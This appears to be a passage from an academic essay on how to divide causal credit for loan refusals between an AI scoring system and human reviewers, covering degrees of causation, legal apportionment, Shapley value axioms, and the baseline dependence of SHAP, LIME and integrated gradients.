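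A more detailed description of the events can also change the degree. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the causal model includes only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, Suzy's degree can rise to 1, and Billy's drops to 0. The second bank could face the same choice between descriptions if its software closed a file in response to the AI's flag a minute before the reviewer's flag arrived.

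*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) defines causal shares that add up to 1. It starts from the NESS test, a legal test under which a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually occurred. Both flags at the second bank are causes under this test, because each is sufficient by itself. To get a factor's share, Braham and van Hees count the sufficient sets in which it is necessary, then divide by the sum of these counts for all the factors. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the NESS test with the definition of cause behind the degree of responsibility.

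Even then, there are two ways to count a cause's share. Suppose a motion passes if voter 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four voters do, and all five vote in favour. One way is to count only minimal sets, which are groups that could pass the motion but couldn't if they lost any member. Voter 1 belongs to one such set and each of the others to three, so voter 1 gets 1/13 and the others get 3/13 each, even though voter 1 could have passed the motion alone. The other way is to count, for each voter, every group that could pass the motion with that voter but not without them. Voter 1 then gets 11/23 and the others get 3/23 each. Braham and van Hees sensibly prefer the second count.

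They also have to decide what to count as one factor. Suppose three firms each dump enough poison into a river to kill all the fish, so each gets a 1/3 share. Then one firm buys another's business and keeps dumping both firms' poison. Each remaining firm now gets 1/2 if we count firms, but the larger one gets 2/3 if we count acts of dumping. Braham and van Hees count acts, and they treat different quantities of one poison as different numbers of equal acts.

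The third bank shows how much the AI's share can depend on how causes are counted. With a cut-off of 40 points, counting the AI and the reviewer as one factor each gives each of them half the refusal, while counting every 10 points as a separate act gives the AI 40%. With a cut-off of 25, the first method gives the AI no share, because its 20 points were neither enough for a refusal nor needed for one. The second still gives it 40%. Counting equal acts is therefore a defensible way to apply the AI's 40% share of the points to the refusal, but it ignores the effect of the cut-off.

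Asked whether causation has degrees, Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, answers yes and no. The thesis explains why with an analogy. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, neither can surround it "a lot", but Alice contributes more to surrounding it if she has longer arms. In the same way, several events can together cause an effect while some come closer than others to causing it alone. In slightly simplified notation, where C₁ to Cₙ together caused E:

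contribution of Cᵢ = P(E | Cᵢ) / [P(E | C₁) + … + P(E | Cₙ)]

Each term is the probability of the effect given only that cause, with the background circumstances held fixed. Suppose that at the first bank the AI flags 20% of files and the reviewer independently flags 60%. The probability of a refusal is 60% given the AI's flag and 20% given the reviewer's, so the AI's contribution is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the bank adjusted the AI to flag 60% of files, its contribution to the refusal of the same applicant would fall to 50%. The contribution also shrinks when we count background circumstances as causes. A driver's drunkenness contributes less to a crash once the list of causes includes the tyres and the camber of the road. Likewise, the AI would contribute less to the refusal if the bank listed whoever set the cut-off.

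| Measure | First bank: both must flag | Second bank: either flag is enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Each flag is a cause of the whole refusal | Neither flag is a cause |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Kaiserman, with the flagging rates above | AI 75%, reviewer 25% | 1 each, because each flag caused the refusal separately |

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, object that rival measures give very different results and that there is no rational way to choose between them. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, denies that there are degrees of causation to measure. She is responding to the argument that civilians aren't liable to attack in war because they contribute so little to it. A bank doesn't need to settle this dispute, but a percentage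 alone is incomplete, because the same flag at the same bank could get 50%, 75% or 100% on the rows above.

### How courts divide damages

Courts have to divide losses even though philosophers disagree about causal shares. When different wrongdoers caused identifiable parts of a loss, as with the two broken contracts, each pays for their own part. Indivisible injuries are harder to apportion. Kaiserman quotes the latest American *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs, according to which there are "no degrees of factual cause". Juries in many US states, including Colorado, assign percentages of fault instead.

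Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover everything from any one of the wrongdoers, whatever that wrongdoer's percentage share. Chockler and Halpern note that if Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together and Billy is broke, Suzy can end up paying the full $100. Kaiserman argues that defendants should instead pay only in proportion to their contribution to causing the harm. To do this, a court would first have to decide what it was comparing. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld considers whether courts could apportion responsibility by comparing causes, and finds that calling one cause more important than another can mean several things.

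Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez, in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), propose game theory as a guide to dividing damages. Suppose a driver injures a pedestrian, causing a loss of €60,000, and a careless surgeon then worsens the injury, raising the loss to €100,000. The surgeon would have done no harm without the accident. The Shapley value averages what each party adds to the loss when counted first and when counted second. The driver adds €60,000 when counted first and €100,000 when counted second, so the driver pays €80,000 and the surgeon pays €20,000. This means the driver bears the first €60,000 alone and the two split the extra €40,000 equally. The driver would in fact have caused the €60,000 loss without the surgeon, but the equal split of the rest is a convention, since both were necessary for it.

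Braham and van Hees don't accept this convention even for dividing causes, because they reject additivity, one of the assumptions behind the Shapley value. Additivity requires that a party's value in two combined games be the sum of its values in each. Braham and van Hees see no reason to expect this of causes, since combining two situations can create an entirely different causal structure.

### Five tests for a number

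Measurement theory studies when numbers represent facts, and it offers a way to detect arbitrary figures. A numerical statement is *meaningful* if describing the same facts differently never changes whether it is true. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" may be true of 20°C and 10°C, but it is false of the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68° and 50°, because it depends on where the scale's zero is. A claim that one rise in temperature was twice as large as another is either true on both scales or false on both.

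The third bank's 40% has the same weakness. If the AI's supplier adds 100 points to every score and the bank raises its cut-off by 100, every applicant gets the same decision. But the AI's 20 points become 120 out of a total of 150, so its share doubles to 80%.

Stating a comparison, such as with a typical applicant, keeps the AI's share from depending on where its scale starts. Suppose our applicant gets 20 points from the AI and 30 from the reviewer, while a typical applicant gets 5 and 20. Our applicant is 25 points above the typical total, and 15 of those points come from the AI, so its share is 60%. Compared with an applicant who has zero points, the share is 40%.

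Five tests follow for any number that claims to measure the contribution of an input or of a system:

- *A stated comparison.* The number must come with the alternative it assumes, such as a typical applicant, a different output or no AI at all. Without one, there is no definite amount to divide.
- *Invariance to arbitrary description.* The number should not change when someone moves the start of a scale, splits one factor into two or merges two into one, if every decision would remain the same.
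- *Stability.* The number should not vary much with accidents, such as which random sample the analyst drew or which of several equally accurate models the developer happened to keep.
- *Checkability.* The number should imply something that another person could find to be false, such as what would happen if the AI's output were different. A rule that every AI contributes 50% to every decision would pass the tests of invariance and stability perfectly and tell nobody anything.
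- *Resistance to the explaining party's choices.* Some conventions will remain after the other four tests. An organisation with an interest in the answer should not be able to get the one it wants by choosing among them. A bank that counts factors as Braham and van Hees do could halve the reviewer's apparent share, or the AI's, by the way it groups their work into acts.

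## The Shapley value and what its axioms establish

SHAP and similar software divide a model's output among its inputs using the Shapley value, the rule that divided the damages between the driver and the surgeon. Much of its appeal comes from a theorem that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions called axioms. The theorem is sound, but Shapley chose the axioms for games, so we have to ask whether they also suit explanations.

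### Shapley's problem

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 to measure what taking part in a game is worth to a player. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes this as an "a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". In these cooperative games, players form groups called coalitions, and each coalition can secure some total for its members.

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives an example in which a pair of gloves is worth $1 and an odd glove is worth nothing. One player owns a left glove, and two others own a right glove each. Together they can make one pair, and they need to divide the $1.

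The Shapley value gives each player the average amount they add when the players arrive in a random order. The owner of the left glove completes a pair unless they arrive first, so their average is $2/3. The owner of a right glove completes a pair only if the left glove's owner arrives first and they arrive second. This happens in one order out of six, so each of them gets $1/6. In a competitive market the right gloves would be worth nothing because there is one too many, but the Shapley value gives their owners some credit for their bargaining power.

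For n players, the formula is:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The *value function* v gives the total that each coalition would produce. The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S.

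When the Shapley value is used to divide a model's output, the inputs are the players. The value of a coalition is the output when only the inputs in the coalition take the applicant's values. The analyst has to fill in the other inputs, and there are several ways to do so.

### The loan application worked through

Suppose the analyst has chosen a way to fill in the missing inputs and run the loan model for every combination of the high debt ratio (D), the missed payment (M) and the short time in the job (T):

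| Inputs that take the applicant's values | None | D | M | T | D, M | D, T | M, T | D, M, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 26% | 62% |

There are six orders in which to add the three inputs. If D comes first, it raises the estimate from 10% to 20%, adding 10 points. M then raises it to 50%, adding 30, and T raises it to 62%, adding 12. The other orders work the same way:

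| Order | D adds | M adds | T adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, T | 10 | 30 | 12 | 52 |
| D, T, M | 10 | 42 | 0 | 52 |
| M, D, T | 30 | 10 | 12 | 52 |
| M, T, D | 36 | 10 | 6 | 52 |
| T, D, M | 10 | 42 | 0 | 52 |
| T, M, D | 36 | 16 | 0 | 52 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **22** | **25** | **5** | **52** |

The missed payment therefore gets the largest attribution, 25 of the 52 points. It adds 10, 16, 30 or 42 points, depending on what is already in place, but never 25, so no single change to the application would show that figure. Anyone with access to the model and the analyst's method of filling in can check it by rerunning the eight combinations and averaging.

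### Four axioms and one rule

The modern list has four axioms. Game theorists set v to zero for the empty coalition, so we subtract 10 from every estimate in the loan game, which leaves the attributions unchanged. N is the set of all players.

- *Efficiency.* The shares add up to the total: Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N).
- *Symmetry.* Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
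- *Null player.* A player who never adds anything gets nothing: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- *Additivity.* If we combine two games by adding their values for each coalition, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

Shapley's original list had three axioms, because one of them covered both efficiency and the null player, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* records.

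Airiau's *The Shapley Value* sets out for students a standard proof that only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms. The proof breaks a game into simple blocks. In each block, a coalition earns a fixed amount if it contains every member of a particular group, and otherwise earns nothing. The axioms determine how to divide each block. Players outside the group get nothing because they are null players. The members get equal shares by symmetry, and by efficiency those shares add up to the block's amount. Every game is a sum of such blocks in exactly one way, so additivity determines the division of the whole game.

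In the loan game, D alone adds 10 points and M alone adds 10, but together they add 40. The extra 20 points appear only when both are present, so they form a block of their own. The same reasoning gives the rest:

| Block | Points | To D | To M | To T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D by itself | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| M by itself | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| D with M | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| M with T | 6 | – | 3 | 3 |
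| All three | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **52** | **22** | **25** | **5** |

The table separates what the model determines from what the axioms add. Of the 52 points, 20 come from D and M acting alone and can be assigned without a convention. The other 32 come from combinations, and the rule splits each combination's points equally among its members, just as it split the extra €40,000 between the driver and the surgeon.

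Without additivity, the other three axioms would not single out the Shapley value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes another rule that satisfies those three, which gives null players nothing and splits the total equally among everyone else. Under that rule, D, M and T would get 17.3 points each, although T never adds more than 12.

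Peyton Young found a way to reach the same answer without additivity. His condition, *strong monotonicity*, compares two games with the same players. If a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in the other, that player's share must be at least as large:

if v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w).

Young's 1982 working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition, efficiency and symmetry. The result appeared in a journal in 1985. The null-player axiom follows from these three conditions.

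The equal split violates Young's condition. Suppose the bank revises its model so that a missed payment adds 10 more points whatever the other inputs are. The applicant's estimate rises to 72%, leaving 62 points to divide. D still adds the same amount to every combination, yet its equal share rises from 17.3 to 20.7. Under the Shapley value, D stays at 22, T stays at 5 and the whole increase goes to M. For explanations, Young's condition is more persuasive than additivity, because it is hard to see why a harsher penalty for missed payments should change the credit given to debt.

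### What dropping efficiency costs

The *Banzhaf value*, which comes from the study of voting power, keeps symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity but gives up efficiency. It averages what a player adds over all coalitions of the other players, with equal weight for each coalition instead of each order:

- D: (10 + 30 + 10 + 36) / 4 = 21.5
- M: (10 + 30 + 16 + 42) / 4 = 24.5
- T: (0 + 0 + 6 + 12) / 4 = 4.5

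These add up to 50.5, so 1.5 of the 52 points are left unassigned. The shortfall comes from the 6-point block that needs all three inputs. Each input is decisive for that block in only one of its four coalitions, so each gets 1.5 points instead of 2. In other games the sum exceeds the total. If any two of three marks raised the estimate by 40 points, and the third made no further difference, each mark would get 20 and the sum would be 60. A bank could rescale the numbers to match the total, but the rescaled rule would no longer be additive.

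Without efficiency, a lender can't say that an input supplied some share of the 52 points. It can still rank the inputs, which is all that American credit law requires. The Shapley and Banzhaf values always rank three inputs the same way, but they can rank four or more differently. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) studies the wider family of rules allowed when the shares don't have to add up.

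### Do the axioms suit explanations?

Efficiency is plainly right for money. If a court awards €100,000, the defendants' payments must add up to €100,000. An explanation doesn't have to divide a sum of money, and *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values in statistics, argues that there is no reason to expect importance to be additive when inputs interact. The bank could instead tell the applicant that debt alone added 10 points, the missed payment alone added 10, and combinations added 32. That would be more faithful to the model than 22, 25 and 5. But the number of possible combinations doubles with each extra input, and few applicants would read a list of thousands. Efficiency makes a short list possible and lets the applicant see that the list accounts for the whole difference.

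A complete division can still be unsuitable for some purposes. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use small invented games to argue that the axioms can mislead a developer who is choosing which inputs to keep. Suppose that three inputs, used alone, would improve a model's accuracy by 3, 7 and 10 points, and that any group does only as well as its best member. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. The third input makes the others redundant, yet they receive 4 of the 10 points because the rule also averages over models without the third input, which a developer would have no reason to build. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) accepts a similar limit for scores that value training examples: satisfying the fairness axioms isn't enough to make a score good for selection. The objection has less force when the scores are used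 to explain a refusal to a loan applicant, because the lender has already chosen the model and its inputs.

Additivity is harder to interpret because a loan model does not look like a sum of two games. It has a natural meaning when the bank averages two models' estimates, since an input's attribution for the average is then the average of its attributions for the two models. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, gives another interpretation for population-wide measures, in which the attributions for two sets of cases add up to those for the pooled set.

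Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. They accept that the axiom gives sensible results when a model adds up its weighted inputs and those inputs are independent. In that case, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value for that input and the average value.

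Their objection concerns models that multiply their inputs. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, the Shapley value gives each input half the output. For inputs of 2 and 50, the output is 100 and each gets 50. But raising the first input by one unit adds 50 to the output, while raising the second by one unit adds 2, so the equal attributions would mislead anyone using them to judge which change would matter most. The equal split is still defensible as a division of credit, because the expected output is zero unless both values are known.

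Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the Shapley value even when applied only to the game at hand, its subgames (here, versions of the loan game with some inputs left out) and the sums and differences of these. So a defender of the Shapley value doesn't have to explain what it would mean to add a loan model to a glove market. Neyman's result doesn't address the objection of Braham and van Hees, who reject additivity for causes altogether. But by Young's theorem, they must also reject at least one of strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry.

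In practice, symmetry rules out favouring some orders over others. If the applicant missed the payment because they had just changed jobs, we might want to count only the orders in which T comes before M. The attributions would then be 18.7 for D, 33.3 for M and 0 for T. If we counted only the orders in which M comes before T, they would be 25.3, 16.7 and 10. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal of this kind, which uses causal knowledge to restrict the orders, and object that the results are sensitive to how much the analyst claims to know. Treating every order equally avoids that problem because it ignores causal knowledge.

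The null-player axiom guarantees less than its name suggests, though it seems the safest of the four. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for an input that is irrelevant to a classification and zero for one that is relevant. Roughly, an input is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the result.

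The Shapley value can give credit to an irrelevant input. Suppose a model classifies people as high risk if they have a past bankruptcy or high debt. In the reference population, half the people have a past bankruptcy and half have high debt, independently, so 75% are high risk. An applicant with a bankruptcy and low debt would be classified as high risk whatever their debt, so the debt is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley values are +37.5 percentage points for the bankruptcy and −12.5 for the low debt. The debt is not a null player, because knowing only that someone has low debt lowers their chance of being high risk from 75% to 50%.

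The −12.5 seems reasonable here, because low debt counted in the applicant's favour but could not get them approved. Giving zero to an input that helped guarantee the result is much harder to defend. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem arises partly because the Shapley value counts every coalition, including sets of inputs that should not count in an explanation. A lender that must name its principal reasons would make a serious error if it listed an irrelevant input near the top.

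The best defence of the Shapley value is normative, and doesn't depend on the axioms being true of causes. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) presents the value as what follows when we choose goals for a division and state them as axioms. On this view, a shared rule is worth having even if it is a convention. If every lender divided outputs in the same way, a regulator could compare their notices, and no lender could switch rules to move an awkward input down the list. This is a good reason to standardise the method of division, but it doesn't show that the resulting numbers are useful for any particular purpose, which is the main point Kumar and colleagues dispute.

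### The cost of an exact answer

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Three inputs have 8, but 20 have just over a million and 30 have more than a billion. Each combination may require many runs of the model. If the analyst fills in the missing inputs from 1,000 past applicants in turn, explaining one refusal by a model with 20 inputs takes about a billion runs.

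For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm avoids most of this work by using the structure of the trees. For other models, analysts usually estimate the values from a sample, for example by drawing orders at random and averaging what each input adds.

In the loan game, 100 random orders give a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 1.2 points for D and 1.4 for M. Halving these errors takes four times as many orders. The true gap between D and M is only 3 points, and their errors tend to go in opposite directions because D tends to add less in the orders where M adds more. About one run in eight would wrongly rank the debt ratio above the missed payment. With 1,000 orders, roughly one run in 10,000 would get the ranking wrong.

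An applicant can't detect these errors by checking the sum, because every order's contributions add up to 52, and so do the averages, however few orders the analyst draws. The estimates can still violate other axioms. For example, two inputs that play identical roles may get different estimates because one happened to come later more often in the sample. *BSED* (2023), which applies Shapley values to systems that detect objects in images, also warns that approximations may not satisfy the axioms.

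### What uniqueness leaves open

The theorem establishes that, for a given set of players and value function, exactly one division satisfies the axioms. It does not provide a way to choose the players or the value function, a limit that Fryer and colleagues also stress.

Suppose the bank treats the debt ratio and the missed payment as a single input called "credit record", so the game has two players. The credit record adds 40 points if it comes first and 52 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 46, and T gets 6. When D and M were separate, their values totalled 47 and T got 5. The model, the applicant and the estimate are the same, so the Shapley value fails the earlier test of invariance to how we group factors. The Banzhaf value does slightly better, because D and M total 46 points whether or not the bank merges them, but T's value still rises from 4.5 to 6.

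The choice of value function matters just as much. To find the estimate for M and T without D, the analyst had to put something in place of the applicant's debt ratio. Suppose another reasonable choice gave 20% instead of 26% and left the other seven estimates unchanged. The Shapley values would then be 24 for D, 24 for M and 4 for T. These satisfy all four axioms, as the original values do, but the missed payment would no longer be the main reason for the high estimate.

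## How the choice of baseline changes the answer

Unlike a coalition, which can form without one of its players, most models can't run with an input missing. To see what the loan model would output without the debt ratio, an analyst has to substitute a different debt ratio. The *baseline* is the case or population that supplies the substitute values. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, three of the best-known attribution methods, all depend on a baseline but use it in different ways.

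### LIME: a straight line near the case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The idea is that even a very complicated model may behave roughly like a simple points table for cases close to the one we want to explain. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts, such as the words of a message or the patches of a photograph.
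2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing. In a text this means deleting words, and in a photograph it means greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using only a limited number of parts. Each part's coefficient is its attribution.

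In slightly simplified notation, the fit chooses the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

where f(z) is the original model's output for the altered copy z, and π(z) is the weight of that copy.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the words with large attributions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The baseline here is the same message with some words deleted, which is easy to understand, but it is less clear what it would mean to delete the debt ratio from a loan application.

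The weight given to each combination also matters when we fit a linear model to the eight estimates for the loan applicant in the previous section. If all eight combinations have equal weight, the coefficients for the debt ratio (D), the missed payment (M) and the time in the job (T) are 21.5, 24.5 and 4.5, which are the Banzhaf values. If a combination's weight halves for each of D, M and T that it lacks, the coefficients become 26, 30 and 6.7. Neither set adds up to the 52-point difference between the applicant and the reference.

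*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the weights that make the fit return the Shapley values. With three inputs, the six combinations of one or two marks get equal weight, and the line must pass exactly through the estimates for none of the marks (10%) and all of them (62%). The coefficients are then 22, 25 and 5.

### SHAP: an average over background data

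SHAP is the method that Lundberg and Lee built on this result. It starts from the model's average output across a population, which is the best guess about an applicant when we know nothing about them. The value of a coalition is the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in that coalition. Software usually estimates it like this:

1. Choose some background data, such as the records of 1,000 past applicants.
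2. To find the value of M and T without D, copy the applicant's missed payment and time in the job into all 1,000 records, but leave each record's own debt ratio in place.
3. Run the model on these mixed records and average the outputs.
4. Do the same for every other coalition, or for a sample of them, and calculate the Shapley values.

Mixing records in this way ignores correlations between inputs, which causes problems of its own.

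If past applicants had an average estimated risk of 18%, SHAP's attributions would add up to 44 points instead of 52.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that the choice of background data can change the quantity being estimated, unlike the number of random orders, which affects only the accuracy of the result. A random sample of the training data gives an estimate of the Shapley values for the whole training set. Another common shortcut is to compress the data into a few typical records, but this changes the population and therefore the quantity that the software estimates, a difference that extra computing time doesn't remove.

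### Integrated gradients: a path from the baseline

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents integrated gradients, a method designed for neural networks, whose gradients are easy to compute. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes.

The gradient at the case itself is a poor attribution because the output may have levelled off. Suppose the estimated risk climbs until debt payments take up 40% of income and stays flat after that. For an applicant at 60%, the gradient is zero, even though debt has raised the estimate a great deal. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

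IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case, so all the inputs change together. Software approximates the integral with a sum, usually of 20 to 300 steps. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). The method doesn't work for models made of decision trees, because their outputs change in jumps.

Integrated gradients is also related to the Shapley value. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the value to games with infinitely many players, each of whom contributes a negligible amount. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019). If we cut the change in each input into many small steps and treat each step as a player, the sum of the ordinary Shapley values for an input's steps approaches its integrated gradient as the steps get smaller, provided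 the model is smooth. Sundararajan and colleagues also offered a proof that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later authors criticised the proof, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) supplies alternatives.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even when they share a baseline. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two limits, one based on income (€1,000) and one based on savings (€3,000), and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients credits the whole €1,000 to the income limit, because it stays the smaller of the two as both rise proportionally from zero. The Shapley value credits €500 to each, because there is no loan if either limit is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same numbers in an abstract example, consider the choice between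 the two answers somewhat subjective.

These disagreements disappear for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that integrated gradients and three other methods all return exact Shapley values for a linear model with a baseline of zero. For linear models, the main remaining disagreement is over which baseline to use.

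### The search for a neutral baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces a model output near zero, such as a black image. The attributions then add up to almost the whole output, and readers can largely ignore the baseline.

However, a black baseline is biased against black pixels. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so these pixels get an attribution of zero, even if they belong to a black cat that the model recognised. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into the distance from the baseline and the gradients accumulated along the way, both of which generally change with the baseline.

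Loan applications have no baseline equivalent to a black image. An applicant with zero income, zero debt and zero months in a job is very unusual. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), data in tables rarely has a neutral reference point, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which deals with neural networks that simulate physical systems, recommends a mean baseline for quantities such as density, which cannot be zero. It also recommends reporting the baseline alongside the attributions, because attributions from different baselines address different questions and may not even be correlated.

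*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) tries to avoid relying on one arbitrary baseline. It uses six for each image: black, white, the median colour, the average colour of the corners and two patterns of random noise. It gives each baseline a fitness score and more weight to those that score well, whereas an earlier method, Expected Gradients, weights its baselines equally. Weighting by fitness may well produce better pictures of what an image model responds to. But we can't use a fitness score to work out whether a rejected applicant wants a comparison with typical applicants or with successful ones.

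*FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference by the model's output instead of its inputs, as the point where the model is most undecided between its possible answers. For a model with two answers, default and repayment, this point would be an estimated risk of 50%. Our bank refuses anyone at 40% or above, so it would refuse the reference applicant too. The attributions would explain why this applicant's risk is 62% rather than 50%, but the applicant wants to know why the bank refused.

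### Why this output and not that one?

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) suggests that analysts choose a relevant baseline rather than look for a neutral one. Every attribution explains why the model produced one output rather than another, and the baseline determines what that other output is. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the sensible baseline is the essays that got an A−, not all the essays.

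Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs to show how much the baseline can change each input's share of the credit, even when the calculations are correct. Both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. If both inputs are 0 in the baseline, each gets half the credit. If the first is 1 and the second is 0 in the baseline, the second gets all of it.

Sundararajan and Najmi found that researchers had applied the Shapley value to models in many ways, with very different results, and concluded that this made the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a justification. They proved a new theorem for Baseline Shapley, which replaces absent inputs with values from one reference case, the baseline, but the new theorem also takes the baseline as given.

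Merrick and Taly trained a model on data from Lending Club, an online lender, and examined one rejected application with an estimated risk of 0.28. They set the threshold so that only 15% of applications were accepted, so comparing this application with all the others mostly meant comparing it with other rejected ones. In that comparison, the number of recently opened accounts got an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got 0.00. When the application was compared only with accepted ones, recent accounts still had the largest attribution, at 0.11, but the other three got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. A borrower who saw only the first set of attributions would wrongly conclude that their credit score, income and debts had nothing to do with why their estimated risk was higher than that of successful applicants.

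A common characteristic can seem unimportant for a similar reason. In another of their examples, a removal company's model recommends only men who are good at lifting, and 90% of the reference population is male. For a man who lifts well, one version of SHAP gives 0.45 to lifting and 0.05 to being male. If the reference population is instead half men and half women, and half of each group lift well, both inputs get 0.375. The model treats being male and lifting well as equally necessary, so it rejects every woman. An auditor who used the company's own, mostly male applicants as the baseline could miss the discrimination.

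The opposite mistake is to use a reference population that hardly resembles real people. Merrick and Taly asked why a model gave one well-educated person a low chance of earning more than $50,000. They first compared this person with imaginary people whose characteristics were spread evenly over every possible value. Almost all the attribution went to the person's lack of capital gains, because nearly every imaginary person had some, even though more than 90% of the real people in the data had none.

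Even with a sensible population as the baseline, a small attribution can conceal large effects, because it is the average of the attributions measured against each member. In a model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals out of a predicted 210. Yet in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, the hour had the largest attribution of any input. Its attribution was positive against some hours and negative against others, and these nearly cancelled out. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend checking the spread of the individual attributions before relying on the average.

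### One scorecard, two main reasons

None of this depends on the model being complicated. Suppose a lender uses an old-fashioned scorecard with three factors, where more points are better. We can compare a rejected applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who just passed:

| | Payment history | Credit use | Length of history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
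| Average of all applicants | 50 | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| **Shortfall against all applicants** | **20** | **10** | **30** | **60** |
| Average of those who just passed | 35 | 35 | 15 | 85 |
| **Shortfall against those who just passed** | **5** | **15** | **5** | **25** |

When the applicant is compared with all applicants, length of credit history is the main reason for the low score and accounts for half the shortfall. If the comparison is instead with applicants who narrowly passed, the main reason is credit use, which accounts for 60% of the shortfall, and the share due to length of history falls to 20%.

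The Shapley method doesn't cause this, because the points are added together and there are no interactions to divide. Each factor's Shapley value is its shortfall with a minus sign.

Both answers are correct, but to different questions. This applicant's credit history is much shorter than the typical applicant's, which is the largest single reason this score is lower than usual. The people who narrowly passed mostly have short histories too, so a short history does little to explain why they passed and this applicant didn't.

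### The comparison groups in Regulation B

The lender has to decide which reason to put in its notice. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of Regulation B, describes two acceptable methods for credit scoring systems. Both pick out the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other uses the average for all applicants.

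These are the two comparisons in the scorecard, so a lender that gives one main reason could lawfully name either length of history or credit use. The regulation doesn't require any particular method, and a lender may use another one if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either example. This test is loose when the two examples disagree. Here, it would make it hard to justify naming payment history as the only reason, but it rules out little else.

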